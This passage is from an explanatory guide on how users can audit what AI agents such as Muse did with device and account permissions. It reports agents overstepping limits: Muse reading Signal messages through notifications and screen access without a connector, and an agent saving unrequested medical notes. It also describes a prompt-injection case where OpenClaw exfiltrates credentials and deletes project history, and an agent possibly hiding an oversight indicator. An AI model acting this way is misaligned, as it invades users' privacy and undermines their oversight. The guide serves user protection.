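# How users can check what an AI agent did with its device permissions

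## What there is to verify and which records can show it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools, apps and accounts on a user's behalf. Before an agent can read someone's mail or book a train, that person has to give it permissions, which are standing authorisations for a kind of access, set in the operating system of a phone or computer or in an online account. Verifying an agent means finding out afterwards which files, messages, sensors and accounts it read or used, by which route, and for what purpose. No single record contains all of this information, because the company behind the agent, the operating system and the services where the user has accounts each hold part of it.

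Meta and OpenAI both released always-on agents for consumers in September 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, connects to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. It reached the UK in November on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp (Levytam, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, 2026). OpenAI calls its agents dots and says a dot can connect to over 4,000 apps (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026).

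Much of the work happens away from the user's device. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). That machine has its own browser, stores the credentials for the user's accounts, and keeps working after the user closes the app. A dot also has its own cloud computer. More of the activity can be local on a Mac, where Muse can work with the computer's own files, messages, calendar, notes and mail, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Tsai's *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (2026). ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, has both cloud and local conversations. The cloud conversations sync across the user's devices, while the local ones stay on the computer, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

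This split matters because a laptop can record only what happens on it. If a machine in a data centre fetches messages directly from the mail provider, the laptop will have no record of the exchange.

### Permission, access, use and purpose

A user who asks what an agent did with her email may want to know any of four things: what the permissions allowed, what the agent accessed, what it did with the data, and why. An access here means one instance of reading or using a file, message, sensor or account. A permission makes accesses possible but is not evidence that any happened.

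Suppose a woman asks her agent to find an unpaid invoice from a plumber. Six months ago she allowed it to read her whole mailbox, but not to send mail. The agent searches for "invoice", gets a list of forty messages and opens six, including a bill from a medical clinic. It tells her how much she owes the plumber and when it is due. It also notes in its memory, which carries over from one task to the next, that she is a patient at the clinic.

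The agent had permission to access all her messages. It opened six and also saw whatever the list of forty displayed. It used one invoice to answer her, and it used the clinic's bill to save a note in memory that she had not requested. Why it did this is less clear. The bill contained the word "invoice", which is an innocent reason to open it but doesn't explain the note. The agent may have saved the note because of a general instruction to remember useful facts about the user, or because someone had hidden a sentence in one of the six messages telling any agent that read it to collect medical details.

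If she looked only at her settings, she might conclude that the agent had read ten years of correspondence. The reply alone would give her no reason for suspicion, since the amount and date were correct. Withdrawing the permission the next morning would stop further reading through that route, but users cannot take back data that an agent has already seen, as Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in Grantham-Philips (2026), *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

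The four questions also call for different evidence. A settings page can answer the first, but only for the moment the user reads it. Permissions change, and some are narrow. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Muse's users can grant read and write access separately and can limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time. Proving access requires a record of the access itself. Use is harder to trace, since a copy the company makes inside its own cloud leaves nothing on the user's device. No record shows purpose directly, so someone has to infer it by comparing the accesses with the task, and sometimes with the material the agent had read just before.

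### The parts of an agent and the places where records arise

The model in an AI agent takes in and produces text and other data. To open a mailbox, for example, it has to produce a request that the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out. The harness also gives the model its instructions, controls which tools it can use and keeps a task going over many steps.

Tools are the operations available to the model, such as searching a mailbox, loading a web page or reading a file. A connector is the setting or component that links the agent to one app or account. An agent can sometimes reach the same information by more than one route. For example, it might read mail through a mail connector, through a browser where the user is signed in, or from files on the disk. A record of one route may not show the agent's use of the others.

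Background tasks are harder to check because they can run without a new request from the user. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule, start when an event occurs, or watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. When the user isn't working with a dot, it reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research, according to Reynar. An access at four in the morning may therefore be normal, and the user has no recent request to compare it with.

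*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and its engineering foundations, describes the path from request to action. The user states a task. The model interprets it together with retrieved content, earlier memory and descriptions of the available tools, and proposes a sequence of actions. Those actions may pass through checks before the tools run. The tools then read or change files, accounts and other resources, and their output may go back to the model, which uses it to plan the next step. Because of this loop, nobody can tell from the original request what the agent went on to do. In the invoice example, the contents of the third message could have influenced what the agent did with the fourth.

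Records can arise at five places along this path:

- The agent's words. It may describe what it did in its reply, in a written summary, or when the user asks. This is its self-report.
- The agent software's log. The harness can keep an action log, a time-ordered record of tool calls, accesses and their results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls the harness a natural point for logging because the agent's actions pass through it, in Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).
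- The operating system. When software on the device uses the camera or opens protected data, the system that grants the access can also note it.
- The remote account. A mail provider or bank can record sign-ins, connected apps and, in some cases, individual actions.
- The network. A router or a monitoring program can note which servers a device contacted, when, and how much data passed. Encryption usually hides the contents.

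A record is independent if the agent's model does not control whatever writes it. Records from the operating system and the remote account normally qualify. The agent software's log is less clearly independent. The model doesn't ordinarily write it, but the company whose product is being checked usually designs it and decides what it includes. The model may also be able to change the log if it is a plain file on a computer where the agent can edit files.

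### Four tests for any record

A record is complete if it includes every access that happened. Completeness matters most when a user wants to prove that something did not happen. One entry can show that the agent opened the clinic's bill, but the lack of an entry shows that the agent did not open it only if the record would have included every opening. A record can also be complete for one route but not for others. For example, a mail connector's log would not include a message that the agent read in a browser.

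The second test is whether the record is unaltered. Someone may have deleted or rewritten entries after the event, and an ordinary text file would not show it. A tamper-evident record makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them. It also does not correct entries that were false when written or supply events that were never recorded.

Attribution links a recorded access to the agent, the task and the person behind it. If an agent works through the user's own browser session, its access may look to the mail provider like the user reading her own mail. An entry that names an app is better, but it still doesn't show whether the user tapped a button or the agent acted on its own.

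The last test is whether the record shows the purpose. A detailed log can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. Chen and colleagues give a hypothetical case with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. A developer asks it to summarise recent issue reports for a software project and update the documentation. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them: it reads a file of cloud credentials, sends the contents to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The log shows only tool calls that each look legitimate. To see what went wrong, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read before those calls and compare the calls with what the developer wanted.

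The table shows how each type of record, in its usual form, does on the four tests. A well-built log can do better than its row indicates.

| Record | Is it complete? | Is it unaltered? | Does it identify who acted? | Does it show the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's words | No guarantee; the account can omit or invent accesses | No protection; the agent can give a new account each time | Only on the agent's word | It gives a reason, but no proof of it |
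| Agent software's log | At best, all actions that pass through the harness | Depends on who can edit it and whether it is tamper-evident | Often the agent and the task | In part, if it keeps the request and the preceding steps |
| Operating system | Only the kinds of access it monitors, and only on the device | Usually outside the agent's control, unless the agent has deep access to the system | Usually the app, rarely the task | No |
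| Remote account | Only that account, in as much detail as the service records | Usually outside the control of the agent and its maker | The user or the connected app; it can confuse the two | No |
| Network | Only traffic past the point of observation; it misses exchanges between clouds | Depends on where the user stores it | Usually the device, sometimes the app | No |

Of the records in the table, only the agent's own account and the agent software's log show much about why the agent acted, and they are also the records that the agent or its maker can influence most. Outside records are harder for them to influence but show less about purpose. A mail provider's entry may be good evidence that software opened a message at 14:02, but it doesn't show that the user had asked for a plumber's invoice. Comparing records partly makes up for these weaknesses. If the provider lists six opened messages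 and the agent's log lists five, the user knows that something is missing, which neither record would have shown alone.

### Auditability in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

Specialists call most of these requirements auditability. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The third, auditability, requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while the agent is working and afterwards. It covers logging, evidence of tampering and the reconstruction of events after an incident.

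According to the report, agent developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also include reasoning traces that show how the agent broke up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent into service, should protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and use them to raise alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

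The definition doesn't specify the authorised parties, and one could read it as meaning only engineers and regulators. The guidance for developers is more specific and calls for audit interfaces that "let end users inspect what the agent did on their behalf". The report also cites an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, which would let users check an agent's actions afterwards without the delay of approving every step.

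The principle is strong on the first two of the four tests. Bengio and colleagues find that regulators and standards bodies are converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Attribution falls mostly under a related principle, traceable identity, which favours agents that visibly act on a user's behalf over agents that pass for the user. One of its examples is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which cryptographically signs its web requests so that the receiving site can verify where they came from. The principle relies on reasoning traces to show purpose. These are more useful than an explanation the agent writes after a complaint, because they date from the time of the action. But they are still the model's own output, and a plausible trace doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one.

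None of this gives users a right to see anything. The Consensus sets out research priorities and good practice but has no legal force. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which the report cites, requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, and a household assistant probably would not count as one merely because it reads its owner's mail.

The report treats the user's ledger as a layer on top of the operator's internal log, so any access the log misses will also be missing from the ledger. Meta says Muse gives its users a "complete audit trail" of past and planned actions. The trail may be complete, but a user would need to compare it with an outside record to confirm that.

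A log that captures every input and output becomes a second copy of the user's private data, and the Consensus cites Google's warning that logs become targets for attack. Encryption can reduce that exposure, but it also changes who can investigate. Meta has announced a version of Muse, planned for before the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the virtual machine and its data. If the action log sits inside that machine, Meta could no longer read it without the user's help, and the user, or someone she trusts with the contents, would have to be the first to examine a suspicious access.

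## Listing what the agent could reach

A list of an agent's permissions shows the most it could have read by official means and helps the user decide where to look for records. A user who suspects misuse should take dated screenshots of every settings page before switching anything off, because changing the settings destroys the best evidence of what the agent could do earlier.

An agent may consist of a phone app, a desktop app, a browser extension and cloud connectors, each with its own permissions. Some agents also use another program's permissions. On a Mac, an agent that the user starts from Terminal, the program for typed commands, generally has the same access as Terminal. The settings then list Terminal instead of the agent.

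### Permissions on computers and phones

On a Mac, the permissions are in System Settings under Privacy & Security. The most important panes are Files & Folders, Full Disk Access (which opens otherwise protected files to an app), Screen & System Audio Recording, and Automation, which covers apps that send commands to other apps. Another pane covers control of the whole computer. It is called Device Control and Data Access in macOS 27.2, which came out on 26 October according to *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here's everything new* (Mendes, 2026). In macOS 27.3, two panes replace it, System & App Protection Override and Accessibility.

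An agent's absence from these panes is weak evidence that it lacks access. Tsai (2026) reports in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that customers of his Mac software keep writing to him about faults in the permission system. Sometimes an app requests Automation access but never appears in the list, or a user adds it to Full Disk Access and can't find it there afterwards. On his test Mac, several copies of one app appear as separate entries that he can't tell apart, and removing one removes the others.

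Windows 11 has a similar page with switches for location, contacts, email, notifications and files, but those switches mainly restrict apps from the Microsoft Store. A traditional desktop program usually runs with the rights of the person who started it, so it can read any file that person can open, take screenshots and read the text in most other windows, all without a prompt. The user can look up the agent under Installed apps to see which kind of program it is. If it's a desktop program, it's safest to assume that it could reach everything in her Windows account.

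Android spreads the same information over several menus, whose names vary with the version and the manufacturer. The permission manager covers contacts, text messages, photos, location and similar data. Special app access covers broader permissions, including notification access and access to all files. Apps with the accessibility permission, which lets them read and operate the screen, have their own page in the accessibility settings. The default apps menu shows which app is the digital assistant, which can receive the text and an image of the current screen when the user opens it.

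An agent can reach less on an iPhone because Apple offers ordinary apps no general permission to read the notifications, files or screens of other apps. The user can review permissions under Privacy & Security, by type of data or by app. The entries to check are those for contacts, calendars, photos, reminders, health data and location. Access to photos can also expose conversations, since photo libraries often include screenshots of them. A third-party keyboard with Full Access can send what the user types to the company that made it.

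### Permissions in online accounts

None of these menus shows what an agent can do in the cloud. When a user connects an agent to her mailbox, the mail provider normally shows a consent screen and then issues a token, a digital key that works without her password. Each token has scopes, which specify the kinds of access it allows. Gmail has separate scopes for reading only message headers and labels, reading whole messages, and sending, plus a full scope that also permits permanent deletion. Microsoft makes similar distinctions and has an extra scope, offline_access, that lets an app renew its token while the user is away, which an always-on agent needs to do.

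Scopes usually limit what an agent can do, but not how much it can see. Read access to a mailbox usually covers all of it, including old bank statements, medical letters and password-reset links from other services. The large account providers list connected apps in their security or privacy settings, where the user can compare the scopes with the agent's own description of the connector. An entry that shows only a sign-in to the agent's service is less serious, because it normally gives the company the user's name and email address but not their mail.

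Some access never appears among connected apps. If a user has signed in to a website through an agent's cloud browser, such as Muse's, the website records an ordinary session, so she has to look for it in the list of signed-in devices. Removing a connector doesn't end that session. She needs to end it on the website, delete the saved login and, to be safe, change the password.

### The reach of the broadest permissions

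An app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export every file on the Mac without asking, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. That includes messages, email, photos and the data of other people with accounts on the same computer. Apple also warns on its confirmation screen that the app can browse websites as the user. This is probably because a browser's files include the cookies that keep the user signed in, so an app that copied them could open the user's bank or email account without a password.

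An agent that can control other apps can reach much of the same data through them. For example, it could read email by operating the Mail app, without access to Mail's files. Apple says an app that the user allows to bypass system protections through System & App Protection Override can fully control the Mac, see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, found that this did not seem to include Full Disk Access, but that an app could still get some protected data by controlling other apps.

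On Android, an app with notification access receives the text of other apps' notifications, including message previews, bank alerts and delivery notices, although recent versions hide many sign-in codes. The app can also dismiss notifications and press their buttons, including a reply button. The broader accessibility permission lets an app read the text in whatever app is open and tap and type there as the user would.

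### Why the list of connectors understates an agent's reach

The settings of an agent usually include a list of its connectors, and it is natural to read this as a list of everything the agent can see. In fact it covers only the official links. Suppose a friend sends a message on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. Nobody between the two phones can read the text, but the recipient's device has to turn it back into ordinary words so that she can read it. From then on software on the device may be able to get the message in several ways, each under a different permission:

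- From a database. Messaging apps store conversations in files. On a Mac, an app with Full Disk Access can open the database of Apple's own Messages app. Signal encrypts its database, so a copy of the file is not enough by itself.
- From a notification. The preview often contains the sender's name and the whole text. On Android, notification access is sufficient.
- From a screenshot. An app that can capture the screen gets a picture of the conversation, and an AI model can read the words in it.
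- From the accessibility tree. Operating systems keep a structured description of what is on the screen, with the text of each label, button and message, so that screen readers can speak it aloud. An app with the right permission can read this text directly and needs no picture.

An agent could use any of these routes even if its settings showed no Signal connector, and closing one would leave the others open.

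Text can also outlast the message it came from. Techlore's *Your Deleted Signal Messages Were Never Really Gone* reports that iPhones stored notifications with message content even after the messages had expired or the user had deleted them, and that police forensic tools could recover Signal messages from that store. Apple fixed the fault in iOS 26.4.2. Forensic tools have much deeper access to a phone than an agent does, so Muse couldn't have recovered messages this way, but the fault shows that a messaging app can't track every copy of its messages.

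### The Reuters test with Signal and the AI Now Institute

The best public evidence of an agent using these indirect routes comes from the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse reminded one employee, who was using it on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister. She wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked.

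A colleague replied that he had been similarly surprised by unsolicited chats about apps he had not connected. He looked into them and found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read push notifications.

Reuters described the woman's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers told Muse to fetch Signal messages on several kinds of device. It succeeded on an Android phone and a Mac laptop without Meta's Connector tool, using permissions it had received during its initial setup. On Android it took the text from the phone's notifications, as the employees had described. On the Mac it combined the accessibility and screenshot functions, which Apple provides so that people with disabilities can operate their computers.

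Muse could not do the same on an iPhone because the system blocked its requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. This fits the narrower permissions that iPhone apps can get, but other devices or versions might not block the same requests. Bot Mutiny also points out that the tests do not show that Muse broke Signal's encryption. Muse didn't need to break it, because the text was already readable on the device.

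Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples Reuters had found "isolated incidents". Paul quotes him as saying that Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That last claim and the colleague's finding about the default could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Android normally makes the user approve notification access on a system screen. If Muse's standard setup leads people to that screen, the employee may have approved the permission without realising that it covered Signal. That would technically be explicit consent, and would explain why she was sure she had given none.

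The testers proved that Muse could get the messages through notifications and would do so when asked. That makes notifications the most plausible explanation for her reminder. But she got the reminder without asking, so confirming what happened would take a record from her own phone.

According to Bot Mutiny, Apple replied that an operating system update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions aimed at agents. But when Reuters published its story on 18 November, that update was two days old and existed only as a beta.

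### Signal's response

Signal announced its own measures on 20 November. They mainly target the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini, and are aimed less at agents such as Muse. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), wrote in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that these assistants scan what is on the screen and that Signal has no control over the captured text afterwards. Signal had used the same defence on Windows 11 the year before, blocking screenshots to keep its messages out of Microsoft's Recall feature.

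On iOS 27, Signal's Block Siri AI setting now prevents screenshots of the app. On Android, the equivalent setting, Screen security, turns on automatically when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen. According to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026), Signal says the Android setting works this way because on many manufacturers' phones Signal can't reliably detect a screenshot attempt once screenshots are off. Users can turn the protection off to take screenshots themselves. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski called the protection a useful new barrier and welcomed that it is on by default (*Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, 2026).

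The barrier would not have stopped what Reuters found on Android, because Muse took the text from notifications, not from the screen. To prevent this, a user has to withdraw notification access or set Signal's notification previews to show neither the name nor the message. Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because agents might also retrieve content from files on the device.

Signal has also been unable to add the protection on macOS, the other system on which Muse read its messages. Whittaker says that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers no easy way to block agents without making the app much worse for users. Mac users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings themselves, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). That setting does not affect Muse. The article also notes that messages remain exposed if the other person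 in the chat has a screen-reading assistant switched on, which users could not discover by taking an inventory of their own devices.

Whittaker wants operating systems to let developers opt their apps out of all AI access, including through the screen, files and notifications. She also wants proper documentation. Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to learn what happens when AI assistants read an app's data. If specialists have to work that hard, ordinary users can't expect to find the answer on a settings page. Whittaker was cautiously optimistic because Google and Apple were both discussing the problem with Signal.

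### Apple's changes to Mac permissions

Before the Reuters story, on 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access on the Mac because of new risks from AI agents (MacRumors, *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents*, 2026). Apple said that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose files, email, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risks. It said that more capable and autonomous agents would make this worse (Pogorelec, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, 2026).

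The details came on 16 November in a second notice, released with the second beta of macOS 27.3. Paul also mentions an earlier complaint by an Inc. columnist that Muse had read private chats on his Mac.

The largest change is to Device Control and Data Access. In macOS 27.2 this is a single switch that lets an app view and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a 9to5Mac report quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). In macOS 27.3 Apple splits it into two permissions. Accessibility is for assistive technologies such as screen readers. System & App Protection Override is for other software that needs to control apps or automate tasks, which includes most agents.

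With the override, the user can choose which apps the agent may control. She could allow Mail but not Messages, for example. Apple explains that each app has a menu next to it with two options. Ask First requires the agent to get her permission before it controls that app, while At Any Time lets it control the app without asking. Ask First is more useful for checking an agent, because the user can compare each request with the task she gave it.

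When a user adds an app to Full Disk Access, the default button lets her choose particular folders. Tsai found that to grant everything, she has to click Bypass System Protections, confirm each type of access with its own red button, and enter her password. An app with limited access appears under Files & Folders, so anyone checking what an agent can reach has to look at that pane as well as Full Disk Access.

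Tsai objects that there is still no read-only option, so an agent that needs to search a folder can also change it. Apps can't tell the system which folders they need, so the user has to work it out from the developer's instructions. The settings show what an agent may open but not why. Tsai quotes Jason Anthony Guy, who expects Apple to add a purpose string, in which the developer briefly explains why the app wants access.

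Apple also added a blue menu bar indicator that appears when one app is controlling another through System & App Protection Override. This is closer to evidence of actual use than any permission list, since it shows that control is happening now. But Apple describes it only for this kind of control, not for an app that reads files through Full Disk Access, and it can't show anything that happens in the cloud. A user who is asleep while the agent works will also miss it.

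Harmless software also triggers the sign. Pogorelec reports that early testers complained on Reddit that it kept appearing for tools they had already approved, such as programs that arrange windows, and that they could not dismiss it. If a window manager keeps the sign on all day, the user will probably stop noticing it. Tsai quotes a 9to5Mac article that explains how to hide it with a Terminal command. An agent that can run Terminal commands might in principle hide it too, so the sign's absence proves little when an agent has that access.

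Developers and writers disagree about whether the changes help. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, thinks they make the permissions clearer and give users more control, as Tsai reports. Nick Heer, another writer quoted by Tsai, worries that frightening warnings for ordinary utilities will make people take all warnings less seriously. His example is a small program that monitors the keyboard so it can mute the microphone while the user types. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, complained that he could no longer leave an agent to work unattended on a Mac, even one that held no data worth protecting. This is a real drawback, because a prompt before each access protects users only if they are there to answer it, and people use always-on agents largely so they can leave them unattended.

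As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released the final version of macOS 27.3. It released a third public beta on 1 December, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). On 7 December it gave developers a release candidate, which will become the final version unless someone finds further bugs, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). Until the final version is out, Macs on the current public release still have the single broad switch.

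Permissions that users have already granted will stay in effect after the update, according to Apple's notice as quoted by Tsai. If a user gave Muse full control under macOS 27.2, Muse will still have full control under 27.3. To get the new limits, the user has to remove the agent from the list with the minus button and add it again with the plus button. If the Mac then offers the choice, the user can select particular folders or apps.

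### A worked inventory for one agent

The woman in the invoice example let her agent read her mail but not send any. Suppose she also installed the agent's apps on her Mac, which runs macOS 27.2, and on her Android phone, and accepted everything the setup screens requested. Later she signed in to her webmail in the agent's cloud browser.

Her mail connector is still read-only, but the agent can now send mail through the webmail session or by operating the Mail app on her Mac. It could have seen the clinic's bill through at least five routes: the connector, the webmail session, the files on the Mac, the Mac's screen and the notifications on her phone.

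| Permission | Data it opens | Other routes to the same data | What to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector with read access | Every message and attachment in the mailbox | Webmail session, Mail's files on the Mac, the screen, phone notifications | The agent's entry among the mail provider's connected apps, then the connector itself |
| Webmail session in the agent's cloud browser | The whole mailbox, with the power to send and delete | Mail connector, the Mail app on the Mac | The session in the provider's list of devices, the saved login and, to be safe, the password |
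| Full Disk Access on the Mac | All files, including the databases of Mail and Messages and the browser's cookies | Control of the apps that display the files | The agent's entry under Full Disk Access; in 27.3, add it again with chosen folders only |
| Device Control and Data Access on the Mac | The contents of every app and window, and everything she types | Full Disk Access, screen recording | The agent's entry; in 27.3, add it again under System & App Protection Override with chosen apps and Ask First |
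| Screen & System Audio Recording on the Mac | Anything visible on the screen, including Signal chats | Device Control and Data Access | The agent's entry in that pane |
| Notification access on Android | Previews of Signal messages and mail, bank alerts | Accessibility permission, the same apps on the Mac | The agent's entry under Special app access; previews in Signal's own settings |
| Accessibility permission on Android | Text in any open app, with the power to tap and type | Notification access, the digital assistant role | The agent's entry in the accessibility settings |

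After revoking these permissions, she can test the result much as the Reuters testers did. A friend sends her a Signal message containing a phrase nobody could guess, and she asks the agent to read her latest message. If the agent repeats the phrase, it can still reach her messages. A refusal is less informative, because the agent may have access and decline to use it, so she should repeat the test on each device and after every major update.

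## Reading the operating system's indicators and access histories

Phones and computers offer two kinds of evidence about whether an agent used its permissions, which a permission list can't show. Indicators are lights, dots or icons that appear while an app is using a sensor, and access histories list which app used which permission over the past day or week. The operating system produces most of this evidence, so the agent's model normally can't edit it. But Apple, Google and Microsoft built these features mainly to expose apps that secretly listen, film or track someone's location. The features record much less about apps reading mail, messages and files, which is a large part of what a personal agent does.

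### What turns an indicator on

On an iPhone, an orange dot at the top of the screen means that an app is using the microphone. A green dot means that an app is using the camera, with or without the microphone, according to Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar*. iPhone Life's *Quick Guide to iPhone Symbols on Top of the Screen* also lists a blue indicator for location use or screen mirroring and a red one for sound or screen recording. The orange and green dots can also mean that an app used the sensor a moment ago, according to the iPhone Life guide. Control Center, the panel that slides down from the top corner, shows the app's name.

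A Mac shows these indicators in the menu bar. Orange means the microphone is in use, green means the camera is, purple means system audio is being recorded, and an arrow means location is in use, according to Apple's *Use Control Center on Mac*. Purple has also meant screen recording since macOS Sonoma, according to Creative Techs' *Sonoma’s New Privacy Awareness Icons* (2023), though Apple's guide doesn't mention screen recording. macOS 27.3 has a separate blue indicator for apps that control other apps.

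A Mac shows only one dot at a time. The dot is green when the camera and microphone are both on, so it would not change if a second app started recording sound during a video call. The top of the Control Center window can show which apps are using each sensor.

When an Android app asks for the microphone, the system checks the permission, notes the use in an internal record called app ops, and then lets the data through. System UI, the part of Android that draws the status bar, follows these records and shows an icon that shrinks to a dot, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*. The icon stays for at least five seconds after a single brief access, or at least ten for location. Tapping it opens a dialog that names every app using the sensor at that moment. The dialog also covers the previous 15 seconds, but if several apps used the microphone or camera in that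 time and then stopped, it names only one of them.

The location indicator is new in Android 17. Google (2026) announced that it would appear whenever a non-system app accesses the location, but the Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules require phone makers to show it only when such an app is in the foreground and uses the precise location. An agent that checks the user's location in the background may therefore not trigger the indicator, and the user would have to check the access history to find out.

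The Windows taskbar shows the name of the app that is using the microphone, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Privacy Dashboard update* (2022). For the camera, Windows mostly relies on the light built into the laptop or webcam. When an app captures the screen through the newer Windows capture interface, a coloured border usually appears around the captured area, but older ways of taking a screenshot show no indicator.

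### Wired lights and drawn dots

The strongest indicator is a light that shares the sensor's power supply. If the camera can't get power without the light getting it too, even software with full control of the computer can't film with the light off. In the MacBook Air and MacBook Pro, the camera can't run unless the light beside it is on, according to heise online's *MacBook Neo*. In some other cameras, the firmware (the software inside the camera) switches the light on, and altered firmware could leave it off.

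An indicator dot on the screen is made of ordinary pixels, so malicious software with enough privileges might paint over it or stop the program that draws it. On Android that program is System UI. An ordinary app can't interfere with it, but an attacker who had taken over the whole system could.

Apple has made the on-screen camera indicator harder to bypass on its newer devices. The MacBook Neo has a dot on the display instead of a separate camera light. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a design meant to stop untrusted software from using the camera without showing the dot, even if the software has root or kernel privileges, the highest levels of control in macOS. In Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026), John Gruber drops his initial assumption that such a dot must be much weaker than a wired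 light. He quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who says the dot comes from an exclave, a part of the chip that runs its own isolated operating system and sends the dot straight to the display hardware. Rambo calls this "almost as secure" as a wired light. The exclave also protects the microphone's dot, whereas the wired light in other MacBooks covers only the camera.

The M4 iPad Pro was the first device with this design, according to iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature*. Older chips lack exclaves, so a missing dot is weaker evidence on older devices. If someone watched a wired light for an hour and it stayed off, the camera did not run during that hour. The absence of a dot drawn by ordinary software supports the same conclusion only if nobody has compromised the system.

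Mac laptops have another hardware protection that is useful for checking an agent that works overnight. On models with Apple silicon or the older T2 security chip, closing the lid disconnects the built-in microphone, and software can't reconnect it, according to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*. An agent on a closed MacBook could still listen through a headset or another external microphone.

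### What the access histories list

An indicator helps only if someone is looking at the screen. To check earlier activity, the user needs an access history, which on an iPhone must already have been turned on.

The iPhone's version is App Privacy Report, under Privacy & Security in Settings. Apple's *About App Privacy Report* says that the report collects nothing until the user turns it on, keeps seven days of data encrypted on the device, and deletes everything when the user turns it off. It lists when and how often each app used the location, photos, camera, microphone, contacts and some other data. It also lists the internet domains that each app contacted, which no other built-in history described here does. The share button at the top exports the report as a file. Because entries disappear after seven days, a user who suspects misuse should export the report that day and every week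 afterward.

Users don't have to turn on Android's Privacy Dashboard. Google's *Manage permissions from the privacy dashboard* says it is in Settings under Security and Privacy and covers seven days in Android 13 and 24 hours in Android 12. Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait* (2024), however, reports that the history covered only 24 hours until an update for Android 15 in late 2024, so phones in use may differ from Google's description. Where the seven-day view is available, users switch to it in the three-dot menu, according to PhoneArena's *Google is now rolling out a Privacy dashboard feature*.

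The dashboard is most detailed for the camera, microphone and location, where it shows a timeline of each app's accesses. For contacts, calendar and phone, it shows only that an app used the permission within the period, according to BGR's *These Built-In Android Features Show Every Privacy Permission You've Ever Granted*. If an agent read the calendar once on Monday and 300 times on Tuesday, the user would see one line. Google's help page describes no export function, so the user has to take screenshots to keep a record.

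According to MakeUseOf, Windows 11 users can see the last seven days of activity by opening Privacy & security in Settings, picking a permission such as Camera and expanding Recent activity. While Microsoft was testing the feature, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could soon let you see which apps might have been* reported that it also covered contacts, location and phone calls and gave the exact date and time of each access. Screenshots are also the simplest way to keep a copy here.

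The Windows history may leave out desktop apps, which Microsoft says might not appear in the privacy lists. If the agent is a desktop app, its absence from Recent activity is weak evidence that it didn't use its permissions. Windows Latest also points out that the history doesn't show hardware use by drivers, the low-level software that operates the hardware.

macOS has no comparable history for apps from other companies. The panes described in Apple's *App privacy access settings* show which apps have asked for access and which have it, but not when they used it. The one exception is the Apple Intelligence Report, which lists requests that the Mac sent to Apple's own AI servers in the last 15 minutes or seven days. It would not include anything that Muse sent to Meta. This is a serious gap, since the Mac is also where an agent can get the broadest access to files.

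### Why much of an agent's work leaves no trace here

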